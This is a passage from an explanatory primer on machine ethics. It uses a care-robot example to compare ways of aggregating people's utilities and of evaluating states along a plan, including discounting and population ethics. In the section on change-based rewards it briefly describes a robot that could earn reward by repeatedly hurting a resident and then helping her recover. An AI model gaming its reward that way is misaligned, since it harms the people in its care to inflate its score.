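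One reply, which the philosopher John Broome developed, is that amounts of welfare may get their meaning only from how we weigh them against each other, including when we take risks. On this view, if 25 is as good for Ada as an even chance of 100 or nothing, it is half as good for her as 100, and the original numbers were on the wrong scale.

The reply is plausible if there is no other way to measure welfare, but sometimes there seems to be one. Two hours of the same pain are plausibly about twice as bad as one, even if Ada's choices suggest otherwise because she hates gambling with her health. A robot that infers her utilities from her choices between risky options can't separate her dislike of risk from how good or bad the outcomes are for her.

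### Sum, minimum and product

Other ways of combining utilities give more weight to people who are badly off. One is to rank outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person. Another is the *Nash product*, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which multiplies people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Take that point to be 0 for both Ada and Ben, and compare an outcome in which they get 9 and 1 with an outcome in which both get 4:

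| Rule | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 8 | (9, 1) |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Nash product | 9 | 16 | (4, 4) |

The minimum and the product both conflict with Harsanyi's assumptions, although many people would agree with their choice here. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ada or Ben gets the 9, with the other getting 1. Each has an expected utility of 5, so both prefer the toss to a certain 4. An agent that applies the minimum or the product to the results refuses the toss even though everyone prefers it, because each result has a minimum of 1 and a product of 9.

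The agent could instead apply the rule to the expected utilities. These are 5 and 5, so it now accepts the toss. But it then violates independence, because both rules treat (9, 1) and (1, 9) as equally good, and independence requires a coin toss between them to be just as good as either. The agent ranks the toss far higher. One can defend this ranking by saying that a toss gives Ben a fair chance, but this defense requires giving up independence.

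The rules also require different information about people. Dividing Ada's utilities by ten changes the outcomes to (0.9, 1) and (0.4, 4). This reverses the rankings by sum and by minimum, but the second outcome still has the higher product. Using the product therefore does not require comparing Ada's units with Ben's, but the ranking depends on the zero point. Adding 10 to all the original figures gives (19, 11) and (14, 14), with products of 209 and 196, so the unequal outcome now ranks higher. To set the zero point, a designer who uses the product has to know what each person would have without the agent's help.

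The minimum is also more extreme than the product. It ranks (1.1, 1.1) above (100, 1), because even a tiny gain for Ben outweighs any loss to Ada that leaves her no worse off than he is.

### When people care about each other

So far, Ada's utility has depended only on what happens to her. But people also care about each other, and the primer models this by separating a person's own welfare xⱼ from what the person wants overall:

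$$u_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j$$

The weight wᵢⱼ is how much person i cares about the welfare of person j, and everyone's weight for themselves is 1. A completely selfish person gives everyone else a weight of 0, and a complete altruist gives everyone a weight of 1.

Suppose two parents are considering a toy that would raise their child's welfare by 4 and lower each parent's by 3, so total welfare would fall by 2. If each parent gives the child a weight of 1 and the other parent a weight of 0, each parent's overall utility is −3 + 4 = +1, so both want to buy the toy, and so does the child. The three overall utilities sum to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 because this sum counts the child's gain three times and each parent's loss only once. If the parents also gave each other a weight of 1, each parent's overall utility would be −3 − 3 + 4 = −2, and they wouldn't buy it.

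The problem affects Harsanyi's third premise as well as the sum. The primer describes a group in which everyone cares a lot about one person, who cares only a little about each of them. If there are ten others, they might each give his welfare a weight of 1, while he gives each of theirs a weight of 0.1. A deal gives him 1 unit of welfare and takes 1 from each of the others. Each of the others' utilities changes by −1 + 1 = 0, and his changes by 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0. Since everyone is indifferent to the deal, the premise requires the agent to be indifferent too, although the deal reduces total welfare by 9. Hänni therefore thinks there are reasons to accept the premise only when people's preferences depend on their own welfare.

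If ten relatives care about Ada as much as they care about themselves and nobody else cares about Ben, a sum of overall utilities counts relieving her pain eleven times and relieving his once. An obvious fix is to sum welfare instead. A preference utilitarian might object that the relatives' wishes are real preferences and should count. That position is consistent, but it gives less weight to helping people whom few others care about.

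The fix also requires the agent to know more about people's motives. Behaviour reveals what people want overall, so an agent that watches a parent buy the toy might conclude that buying it is good for the parent. To find the parent's own welfare, the agent would have to subtract the part of the motive that comes from love for the child.

### When people have different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the lotteries have known probabilities. If two people disagree about those probabilities, a fixed weighted sum can leave both of them worse off by their own estimates. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

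The robot could cut the cake in half whatever its color, which gives each of them 20. It could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

No fixed weights produce the policy that gives both people 27. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Halving it scores 20, which is the best choice whenever r is between one third and two thirds. Outside that range, the person with the larger weight gets the whole cake whatever its colour. At the two boundaries the robot can break ties by colour, but Critch shows that even this can't give both people 27.

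A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for another. Critch proves that, for two parties, such a policy must choose each action to maximise

$$w_1\,P_1(o \mid a)\,E_1[U_1] + w_2\,P_2(o \mid a)\,E_2[U_2]$$

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here Pⱼ(o | a) is the probability that party j's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed, given the actions it took. Eⱼ[Uⱼ] is party j's expected utility according to that party's own beliefs. The weight of each party therefore shifts with how well its beliefs predicted the observations.

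The proof combines the two parties' problems into one, in which a hidden coin flip decides which party's beliefs about the world are true, and only that party's utility counts. The machine doesn't see the result, so it uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability of each outcome from its observations. These probabilities are the shifting weights. If the parties have the same beliefs, the observations don't change the weights, which gives Harsanyi's weighted sum as a special case.

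Suppose Ada and Ben start with equal weights. Ada puts the probability that Ben will fall if he gets up alone at 0.9, and Ben puts it at 0.2. He gets up alone and falls. Multiplying each person's weight by the probability they gave the fall yields 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Ada and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for Ben. Dividing by their sum, 0.55, gives new weights of about 0.82 and 0.18. After a second observation with the same probabilities, the weights would be about 0.95 and 0.05.

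### Is it fair to reward good predictions?

The argument for shifting weights is that everyone agrees to them in advance and expects to gain. Critch compares the policy to a bet that the machine settles by giving the winner more influence. Such a policy makes sense for two companies or states that are negotiating over a shared machine and might otherwise build competing ones.

But Alice and Bob agree on the policy only because they disagree about the cake, and they can't both be right to expect 27. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, each will get 15 on average, less than the 20 from sharing. Their agreement is then poor evidence that the policy is good for them.

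The policy looks even worse for moral patients, whose interests don't depend on how well they predict. Ben's interests lose most of their weight because he fell, just when he needs the robot most. A person with dementia would gradually lose influence to everyone who better understands what is going on. The robot could instead keep the weights fixed and use its own best estimate of the probabilities to calculate everyone's expected utility. Ada and Ben would then miss out on some bets they want to make, but neither would lose the robot's care because of a wrong prediction.

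Critch doesn't present Pareto optimality as sufficient for a good agreement. A policy that maximises one party's utility and ignores the other's is also Pareto optimal. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't. If the machine has to ask people what they believe, they may have an incentive to lie.

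The losing party may also be tempted to leave. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) derives the same theorem and suggests that it could make contracts more attractive, provided that the parties still uphold them once the implicit bets are settled. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) examines how a losing party would see its prospects. In its experiment, an agent moved around a grid with two goals, one for each party. The first party believed that every move would succeed, and the second believed that each move had a 20% chance of going in an unintended direction.

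When every move did succeed, the agent first headed for the second party's goal, then turned towards the first party's after eight successful moves. Under the second party's beliefs, eight successes in a row have a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of the weights had shifted by a factor of about six. Desai and colleagues estimated the second party's expected reward at each step by running 100 simulations based on that party's beliefs. The estimate stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply.

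In a world where moves could slip, the first move slipped. The first party had been certain this was impossible, so its weight fell permanently to 0. The experiment had no real parties who could walk away, but it shows that a losing party may have little warning before it has a reason to leave.

### Who is in the sum?

All of these rules start from a list of people. Nashed and colleagues use the philosophical term *moral community* for the set of agents whose welfare a system should consider. In their framework, the system can include a model of a member, which specifies the states that member can be in and how good each state is for them. They call a system *inclusive* if it models every member, *selective* if it models only some, and *exclusive* if it models none.

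An exclusive system can still protect people through rules, but its moral community is implicit. For example, a self-driving car's duty to stay in its lane protects its passengers and other motorists, but may not reflect what cyclists or construction workers need. Nashed and colleagues argue that developers are less likely to forget someone if they have to list and model everyone. That is probably right, but "inclusive" only means that the models match the list. A robot that models just Ada and Ben is still inclusive if the care home's designer never thought of the nurse as a member of the moral community.

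Being on the list also protects people to different degrees, depending on the rule. Nashed and colleagues compared three rules for a car that has the right of way where two lanes merge. The car loses a point for every time step until it has merged, and can either continue or let another car in first. Each rule limits which policies it may use, up to some tolerance:

- The act utilitarian rule requires actions whose total expected value for the other drivers is within the tolerance of the highest possible total.
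- The Golden Rule forbids any action that reduces the expected value for any one driver by more than the tolerance.
- The veil of ignorance hides certain facts, such as which lane a car is in, and requires the car's own prospects to be within the tolerance of those of any other driver in an otherwise identical situation.

Without any rule, the car always continued. Under the utilitarian rule, it always let others in at tolerances below 1.8, sometimes did so up to 3.8, and always continued above that. Under the Golden Rule, it sometimes let others in at tolerances below 0.48 and always continued above that. These thresholds aren't directly comparable, because one applies to a total and the other to each driver separately. With the lane hidden, no policy satisfied the veil of ignorance at a tolerance below 1.69, and above that the car always continued.

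A more important difference appeared when Nashed and colleagues added a risk of causing an accident in some states. At tolerances below 0.5, no policy satisfied the Golden Rule, because in at least one state every action put some driver at too much risk. The utilitarian rule always allows some policy, since some action always has the highest total, but that action can impose a large expected loss on one driver if the others gain enough. Nashed and colleagues consider it an advantage that the Golden Rule can fail to give an answer, because this forces the designers to reconsider whether the car should be making the decision.

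### When an action creates new people

Some actions affect who will exist, and therefore whose utilities the agent should combine. Eckersley mentions medical systems that allocate scarce resources, trading off some people's length and quality of life against other people's fertility. Harsanyi's theorem gives little guidance here, because it assumes that each person has preferences over all outcomes, including those in which that person never exists.

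Adding up utilities and averaging them give the same ranking for a fixed group, but they can give different rankings when an action changes the group's size. Suppose two people have a welfare of 8 each, and an action would create a third with a welfare of 2. The action raises the total from 16 to 18 but lowers the average from 8 to 6.

Both rules have consequences that most people find hard to accept. Maximising the total leads to the *Repugnant Conclusion* that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living is better. Maximising the average avoids this but leads to a version of the *Sadistic Conclusion*. If a hundred people have a welfare of 90, adding a hundred more with a welfare of 80 lowers the average to 85. Adding a single person in agony, with a welfare of −100, lowers it only to about 88, so an agent choosing between the two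 by average welfare would create the person in agony.

A cleverer formula wouldn't avoid all such problems. Eckersley presents a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius showing that no consistent ranking of populations can satisfy four plausible conditions. An illustration needs four populations:

| Population | Total | Average | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 people at 90 | 900 | 90 | |
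| B: the same 10 at 91, and 10,000 more at 1 | 10,910 | 1.09 | B is no worse than A, because everyone in A gains and the added lives are worth living |
| C: 10,010 people at 2 | 20,020 | 2 | C is at least as good as B, because everyone is equal and the worse-off majority gains |
| D: 10,010 people at 3 | 30,030 | 3 | D is better than C, because everyone is better off |

The fourth condition is that some population of very happy people, such as A, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, such as D. But the other three conditions imply that D is better than A. Total utility violates the fourth condition because it ranks D first. Average utility violates the condition that links A and B, since adding the 10,000 people lowers the average from 90 to 1.09.

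Mixing the two rules only postpones the problem. For example, suppose an agent maximises the total plus 1,000 times the average. A then scores 90,900 and D scores 33,030, so the agent prefers A. But if D had ten times as many people, it would score 303,300 and the agent would prefer D. Eckersley argues more generally that a mixture that seems sensible for today's population can leave the average with almost no effect on the result once technology allows a much larger population.

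Learning the ranking from people doesn't help either. If their judgements about pairs of populations follow the four conditions, those judgements form a cycle, and an agent that must produce a single ranking will have to override some of them. Eckersley also worries that, because such methods pool the preferences of people who already exist, those people may dictate to future generations. Hibbard's agent, which asks today's people to rate possible futures, has this problem.

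Eckersley concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't use a utility function in the strict sense. They should instead be able to treat two outcomes as incomparable. He proves that, in a circle like this one, the agent has to leave at least two comparisons open. If it leaves only the comparison between A and D open, the other three still imply that D is better.

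The theorem alone doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because it applies only where actions change who exists. It is no objection to a utility function for the care robot. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between other goals, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but acknowledges that researchers have done much less mathematical work on them. Leaving comparisons open doesn't tell the agent what to do. It could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, or look for another option that is clearly better, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal. If the agent allocates fertility treatment, even doing nothing affects who will be born.

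## Which states along a course of action should be evaluated?

Combining Ada's and Ben's utilities, by addition or in some other way, gives the agent one number for each state. But a course of action passes through several states, so the agent still has to judge it from a series of numbers. In the care home, whether the robot should go to Ada or to Ben first depended on which states were evaluated.

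In a second example, Ada has a painful hip, and the home can treat it in one of three ways over the next three weeks. Plan A continues her present treatment. Plan B is a course of physiotherapy that hurts at first but later lets her walk again. Plan C is a strong painkiller that works very well in the first week and then gradually loses its effect. The choice affects nobody else, and total welfare is 5 at the start.

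| Plan | Start | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no change) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B (physiotherapy) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| C (painkiller) | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

### Five rules

Let wₜ be the total welfare in the state after step t, so that w₀ is 5 here, and let T be the last step. The value V of a plan could then be any of the following:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Final state:} \quad & V = w_T \\
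\text{Cumulative:} \quad & V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, w_t \\
\text{Worst state:} \quad & V = \min_{1 \le t \le T} w_t \\
\text{Change-based:} \quad & V = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,(w_t - w_{t-1}) \\
\text{Whole history:} \quad & V = U(s_0, a_1, s_1, \ldots, a_T, s_T)
\end{aligned}$$

*Final-state evaluation* uses only the welfare of the state in which the plan ends. *Cumulative evaluation* adds up the welfare of every state the plan visits, with or without discounting. *Worst-state evaluation* uses the welfare of the worst state. *Change-based evaluation* adds up the rises and falls in welfare from each state to the next. *Whole-history evaluation* allows the utility function U to depend in any way on the states s and the actions a, so the other four rules are special cases.

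These rules disagree about Ada's hip:

| Rule | A | B | C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | 5 | 9 | 4 | B |
| Sum, γ = 1 | 15 | 13 | 19 | C |
| Worst state | 5 | 1 | 4 | A |
| Changes, γ = 1 | 0 | +4 | −1 | B |
| Changes, γ = 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 | +2 | C |
| Sum minus twice the largest fall | 15 | 5 | 13 | A |

The last row shows one of many possible whole-history rules. It might appeal to someone who thinks sudden deterioration is bad in itself. Subtracting the largest fall only once would give 15, 9 and 16, and the painkiller would rank first.

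### Levels and changes

With γ = 1, change-based evaluation ranks plans exactly as final-state evaluation does. The changes in plan B are −4, +2 and +6, and written out in full their sum is

$$(w_1 - w_0) + (w_2 - w_1) + (w_3 - w_2) = w_3 - w_0.$$

Each intermediate welfare level is added once and subtracted once, so only the final and initial levels remain. The initial level is the same for all three plans, so it can't affect their ranking. If a designer rewards a robot for every improvement and penalises it equally for every deterioration, the bad weeks of physiotherapy therefore don't affect the robot's total reward, though the designer may think it reflects everything that happens along the way.

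Both halves of the reward are necessary. If the robot gained points for improvements but lost none for deterioration, plan B would earn 2 + 6 = 8 points and plan C would earn 4. The robot could also earn any number of points by repeatedly hurting Ada and then helping her recover.

Discounting prevents the cancellation because it gives a fall and the rise that makes up for it different weights. With γ = 0.5, the changes in plan B add up to −4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = −1.5, and those in plan C to 4 − 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 = 2. The painkiller (plan C) gets the higher total because the first change has the most weight.

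Discounted changes are in fact a form of cumulative evaluation. A rise of 1 that lasts forever adds 1 to every later state, and with γ = 0.5 this is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 from the moment it happens. Counting the rise once, when it happens, therefore gives half as much as counting its effect on every later state. If the last state of each plan persists forever, the discounted sums of welfare are 10 for A, 7 for B and 14 for C. Halving them and subtracting the initial 5 gives 0, −1.5 and +2, the same figures as before. In general,

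$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}(w_t - w_{t-1}) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} w_t - w_0,$$

provided that welfare stays within some bounds. So a designer who rewards changes is choosing between the final state and the discounted sum, and the choice depends on a number that looks like a technical setting.

### Judging a plan by where it ends

If an agent judged each action by the state immediately after it, it would choose the painkiller, since no other treatment gets Ada to 9 within a week, and would never start the physiotherapy. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, use this kind of case to argue that a machine should judge plans as a whole. If it judged every action in isolation by utilitarian standards, it could never accept a temporary loss, even one needed to reach a far better state later.

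Lindner and colleagues describe a state as a set of facts, such as "the hip is healed". A utility function gives each fact and each action a number, which is negative for bad ones. When a principle judges a plan by its consequences, the plan's value is the sum of the numbers for the facts that are true in its final state. A plan is permissible under their utilitarian principle only if no state that the agent could have reached has a higher value. Intermediate states count only if the person who builds the model carries the relevant facts forward to the final state. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, a 2022 paper, uses the same sum over the facts of the final state.

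The rule needs a definition of "final". If the home evaluated plan C after one week, the plan would end at 9 and be as good as the physiotherapy. Lindner and colleagues deal with this by allowing events at fixed times in the model and extending every plan with empty actions until the last event is over. Their version of the trolley problem shows why. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which diverts it to a track where it will kill one man. In the first step the trolley moves onto one of the tracks, and in the second it hits whoever is there. The five people's survival has a value of 5 and their death −5, while the one man's survival has a value of 1 and his death −1. After the first step everyone is still alive, so the total is 6 whether or not the bystander pulled the lever. After the second step the total is 4 if she pulled it and −4 if she didn't.

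This works if the modeller knows which events are coming. If they forget to include the painkiller wearing off, they will get the wrong final state for plan C, and the calculation has no later state that could correct it.

*Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics* (Limarga, Song and colleagues, 2024) also evaluates plans by their final states. Its utilitarian principle permits the plans whose end states have the greatest "goodness" of all available plans. Another principle, which the paper labels hedonism, permits any plan that ends in a better state than the initial one. Both principles permit only the physiotherapy among Ada's treatments. When every option makes things worse, the utilitarian principle still permits the least bad plan, but the hedonist one permits nothing.

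In the paper's main example, a fire breaks out at the top of an office building. A robot can put out the fire, evacuate the employees or call the fire department, in any order, and the employees will be injured unless it evacuates them at once. When goodness is the number of uninjured employees, the utilitarian principle permits exactly the plans that begin with the evacuation. The hedonist principle permits none, since nobody was injured at the start and no plan can improve on that.

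The delay matters under the utilitarian principle in this example because the injuries last until the end of the plan. If the employees choked on smoke for ten minutes and then recovered completely, a plan that left them there would end with as many uninjured people as one that got them out sooner.

### Consequential equivalence

Limarga and colleagues turn this feature into a formal property, *consequential equivalence*. If an ethical principle permits a plan π, and another available plan π′ ends in the same state, then the principle must permit π′ too:

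$$\pi \in EP(\Pi, s_0) \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{state}(\pi) = \mathrm{state}(\pi') \ \Rightarrow\ \pi' \in EP(\Pi, s_0)$$

Here Π is the set of available plans, s₀ is the initial situation, and EP(Π, s₀) is the set of plans the principle permits. All five principles in the paper, including three about harm, have this property, which Limarga and colleagues consider the hallmark of consequentialism.

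Limarga and colleagues evaluate only the state, which they define as the set of facts that hold in a situation, so the record of how the robot reached that state can't change the evaluation. The situation calculus, the logical language they use, would have allowed other choices. A "situation" in this language includes the list of actions that led to it, so two plans normally end in different situations even if the world looks the same after both.

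Consequentialists probably should not accept that only the end state of a plan matters. They judge an act by its consequences, and the consequences of physiotherapy include two bad weeks as well as a good hip. Bentham held that the value of a pleasure or pain depends partly on its duration, which makes little sense if only the last moment matters. Two plans with the same end state have the same consequences from that point on, but a classical utilitarian would also count what happened before.

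Consequential equivalence is more plausible if a state records everything of value that has happened so far. But then two plans would rarely end in the same state unless they had gone equally well all along, so the property would rule out very little.

### Suffering that leaves no trace

Suppose Ada's hip is dislocated, and the robot can put it back with or without an anaesthetic. Without it, she is in agony for ten minutes. The robot also gives her a drug that prevents her from remembering the procedure. Either way, an hour later the hip is in place and nothing else about her has changed. If her welfare before, during and after the procedure is 5, 5 and 5 with the anaesthetic, and 5, −20 and 5 without it, the sums are 15 and −10. The final states are identical, so final-state evaluation gives the robot no reason to use the anaesthetic.

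A state in a model contains only the details that the designer put in, so suffering may leave no trace in it. This is a problem for the rule even if, as a defender could say, real suffering always leaves something behind, such as a changed nerve or a loss of trust. And even if the state recorded all suffering, the record would not be what made the suffering bad. Suppose the only remaining trace of Ada's agony is an entry in the robot's log. The entry harms no one, and the agony would have been just as bad for her if the robot had never written it.

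Even if only what lies ahead can matter, a robot choosing before the procedure has no reason to ignore the ten minutes of pain, because they still lie ahead. Someone deciding what to do *after* the procedure can sensibly disregard the pain, since nobody can change the past.

The case of early sacrifice doesn't require final-state evaluation either. It shows that an agent shouldn't judge each step in isolation, and cumulative evaluation doesn't do that. Over three weeks the sum favours the painkiller, but the benefits of physiotherapy have barely begun by then. If the last state of each plan persists, the totals develop as follows:

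| Further weeks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 13 | 19 |
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| 2 | 25 | 31 | 27 |

After two more weeks, the physiotherapy has the highest total, and it stays highest from then on. Plan B starts 6 points behind plan C and gains 5 a week, so it catches up in slightly more than one week.

By the same arithmetic, evaluating only the final state is a reasonable shortcut when that state lasts much longer than the plan, because its welfare then dominates the sum and both rules will usually agree. The trolley problem meets this condition, since the plan takes two steps and death is permanent. A care robot doesn't meet it, because residents live through the robot's plans all day. The shortcut also fails if the final state won't last, for instance because someone is about to undo what the agent has done.

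Neither rule depends on who makes the sacrifice. Ada may well accept two bad weeks for the sake of her own hip. If Ben had the bad weeks and Ada got the benefit, the total welfare of every state could be the same, and each rule would then give the same verdict as before. Someone who objects to that trade is objecting to how the model combined Ada's and Ben's utilities, and choosing different states to evaluate won't address the objection.

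### Permanent harm markers

A modeller can evaluate only the final state and still make past harm count. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding harm facts to the model, which become true when a harm happens during the plan and stay true from then on, even if the harm heals. The final state after the procedure without anaesthetic would contain the fact "Ada has been in agony", so it would differ from the final state of the painless version.

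Lindner and colleagues introduce these markers for a principle that forbids causing harm. Without them, the principle allows a robot to injure someone as long as the injury has healed by the end of the plan. A marker records the injury as a bad fact in the final state, which would be absent if the robot had left out the harmful action. However, the marker is the same whether the pain comes from cruelty or from physiotherapy. If two weeks of pain trigger a marker, the principle forbids the treatment no matter how much Ada gains from it.

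Under a utilitarian principle, the marker needs a numerical value. Suppose it comes on whenever total welfare falls below 4, which happens only in plan B, the physiotherapy. If the marker is worth −3, plan B ends at 9 − 3 = 6 and is still the best plan, but if it is worth −6, plan B ends at 3 and is the worst. Whatever its value, the marker counts the same for one painful week as for ten, because it records only that welfare fell below 4, not for how long.

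To reflect duration and severity, the modeller could include a running total of welfare in the state. Evaluating that total in the final state gives 15, 13 and 19, the same values as the cumulative rule. The choice between the two rules can therefore always be restated as a choice about what the state includes. We learn little from a designer's claim that only the end state counts until we know what that state records. Promises and duties also raise the question of what else a state might usefully record.

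### Testing every state

Markers record a violation for later judgement. A planner can instead reject an unacceptable state as soon as it appears in a plan, and some conditions call for this while others don't. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, have a constraint for each kind:

- *Dont-disturb* requires that a condition which holds at the start still holds after every action.
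- *Restore* requires only that it holds again after the last action, and gives way if it conflicts with the agent's goal.

Deleting a file that has no backup violates a dont-disturb constraint. Uncompressing a file to search it does not violate a restore constraint if the program compresses it again afterwards. Suppose the condition is that Ada's welfare is at least 5. As a dont-disturb constraint, it allows only plan A, because the physiotherapy violates it in the first week and the painkiller in the third. As a restore constraint, it rules out only the painkiller, leaving plans A and B.

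In Weld and Etzioni's model, dont-disturb constraints override human orders, and human orders override restore constraints. This combination is attractive because it can treat different kinds of facts differently. An open drawer, for example, matters only if it stays open. Neither constraint seems right for Ada's pain, because a little pain is worth accepting for a good reason but a lot isn't, and these constraints can't express that trade-off.

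In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) test what each action newly brings about. Their agent gives a weight to each of its values, such as privacy, and a weight to each proposition with respect to each value. A proposition fails if its weight for a value is lower than the weight of the value itself. In their example, one value has weight 2 and the proposition p₁ has only weight 1 for that value, so the agent may not take any action that makes p₁ true, even one that also achieves its goal.

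The test applies to every action, so it rules out an action that makes p₁ true even if a later action would make it false again. But the test doesn't cover bad facts that were there from the beginning. In the example, p₁ is true at the start, and the agent may choose either a plan that removes it or one that leaves it in place. If the failing proposition is "Ada is in severe pain", the test would prevent the robot from starting the physiotherapy if she wasn't in severe pain yet, and would allow it to ignore her if she was. Wyner and colleagues also define a stricter kind of action, which must remove any unacceptable proposition among its own preconditions, but the agent isn't obliged to take such actions.

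Worst-state evaluation is a numerical version of these tests. It compares plans by their lowest points, so it doesn't need a threshold, and it guarantees that nobody reaches a terrible state if the agent could have avoided it. A serious drawback is that it ignores every state except the worst, so it ranks a plan with welfare levels of 4, 4 and 4 above one with 3.9, 100 and 100. It also counts an hour at the lowest point as much as a lifetime there.

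The rule is also least useful when things are already going badly. If Ada's welfare will be 1 next week whatever the robot does, a plan that continues with 3 and 9 has the same worst state as a plan that leaves her at 1 for good, so the rule gives the robot no reason to prefer either. A designer could break the tie by comparing the second-worst states, then the third-worst, and so on. The robot would then help Ada, but it would still choose plan A over plan B in the original example.

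### Evaluating the history as a whole

The order of welfare levels can matter as well as the levels themselves. Reversing the painkiller plan gives welfare of 4, 6 and 9 instead of 9, 6 and 4. Both series sum to 19 and have a worst state of 4, but many people would prefer the improving one. Final-state evaluation also favours it, by 9 to 4, but for the wrong reason, since it would favour that series just as strongly if the first two weeks had been torture.

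In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) evaluate whole histories without assigning welfare numbers to states. They write each of the agent's values as a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of states. Besides "and" and "not", it has operators for "in the next state" and "until", from which one can define "always" and "eventually". A value might be that Ada's welfare is always at least 4, or that it eventually reaches 9. A plan satisfies a value if the formula is true of the history the plan produces.

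Usually no plan satisfies every value, so Grandi and colleagues sort the values into levels of priority. The agent compares two plans at the highest level and moves to the next only if they satisfy the same values there. In the quantitative version, it counts the satisfied values at each level. In the qualitative version, a plan is better only if it satisfies every value the other does at that level and at least one more, so some pairs of plans cannot be ranked.

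Priorities are necessary because only counting the values satisfied can give absurd results. Grandi and colleagues give the example of a robot that must either kill a human or leave a door open. Each option satisfies one of the robot's two values, so without priority levels the options would be equally good.

If the first-level value is "always at least 4" and the second-level value is "eventually reaches 9", the first rules out plan B and the second favors C over A. If the second value is instead that Ada ends no worse off than she began, A beats C. These formulas are easier to understand and discuss than a table of weights. But each is either true or false, so a week at 3.9 violates the first value just as a week at −50 does, and no benefit at the second level can make up for a violation at the first. Grandi and colleagues work with a single agent in a known environment where the result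 of every action is certain. If results were uncertain, a planner would have to decide how much risk of violating a higher value is acceptable.

If a utility function can evaluate the whole history, it can give 1 to any history and 0 to all others, so for anything an agent might do, some utility function makes it optimal. Saying that an agent maximises a utility over histories therefore rules out no behaviour. The ethical content has to come from the restrictions that a designer puts on the function, such as requiring it to add up the welfare of all states. With this restriction, the Bellman equation also applies directly, whereas an arbitrary function of the history would need states that record the relevant past.

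### Futures without an end

The sums so far have had a finite number of terms. If the last state of each treatment persists forever, all three sums grow without limit. A robot that maximised total welfare would then have to treat a welfare of 9 a week forever and 4 a week forever as equally good, because both totals are infinite. An undiscounted sum over an endless future may therefore not rank any courses of action.

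Economists who study growth over endless periods compare such plans without discounting by using the *overtaking criterion*, which ranks one plan above another if its running total stays higher from some step on. The physiotherapy overtakes plan A in week 4 and the painkiller in week 5, so it is the best of the three. If two plans lead to the same welfare at every step after some point, the criterion ranks them by their total welfare up to that point. The criterion resembles Oesterheld's proposal to compare infinite histories by adding up their differences, but it requires adding them in chronological order.

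Some pairs of plans cannot be ranked by which one's total welfare overtakes the other's for good. Suppose one plan produces welfare of 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another produces 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6. The lead changes at every step, so neither plan overtakes the other for good.

A worse problem is that there may be no best plan, even when the criterion can compare any two plans that stop waiting. Suppose Ada has a welfare of 1 while she does physiotherapy, and each week of it raises by 1 the welfare she will have forever once she stops. One more week lowers her welfare once and raises it forever afterwards, so waiting another week always overtakes stopping now. An agent that therefore waits every week will leave her at 1 forever, which is the worst outcome available. Wyeth and Hutter's agent that always gains by waiting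 one more step has the same problem.

Another way to avoid infinite totals is to maximise the long-run average welfare per step. For the three treatments, the averages are 5, 9 and 4, the same as the values of the final states. In an endless future, this rule is equivalent to final-state evaluation whenever a plan settles into a lasting state. The average ignores anything that lasts only a finite time, so a plan that began with a thousand years of agony and then stayed at 9 would score as well as the physiotherapy.

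Discounting solves the mathematical problems more thoroughly. If γ is below 1, the weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so if welfare never exceeds M, no plan can be worth more than M/(1 − γ). In the example of endless physiotherapy, a γ of 0.9 gives the agent a reason to stop. A permanent rise of 1 that starts next week is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 today, so once Ada could live at 10 instead of 1, another week of treatment loses at least as much welfare as it gains.

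But γ also affects the verdict, as it did in the care home. With the last states persisting forever, the discounted sums are:

| γ | A | B | C | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 7 | 14 | C |
| 0.9 | 50 | 76.6 | 46.8 | B |

The verdict changes from painkiller to physiotherapy at a γ of about 0.735. A designer could not determine from the facts about Ada's hip whether to set γ above or below that value.

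How much γ discounts the future also depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 discounts by only 1% per step, but if the care robot makes a decision every ten minutes, there are 144 steps in a day. Pain at this time tomorrow would then count for about 23% (0.99¹⁴⁴) as much as the same pain now, and pain a week from now would count for almost nothing.

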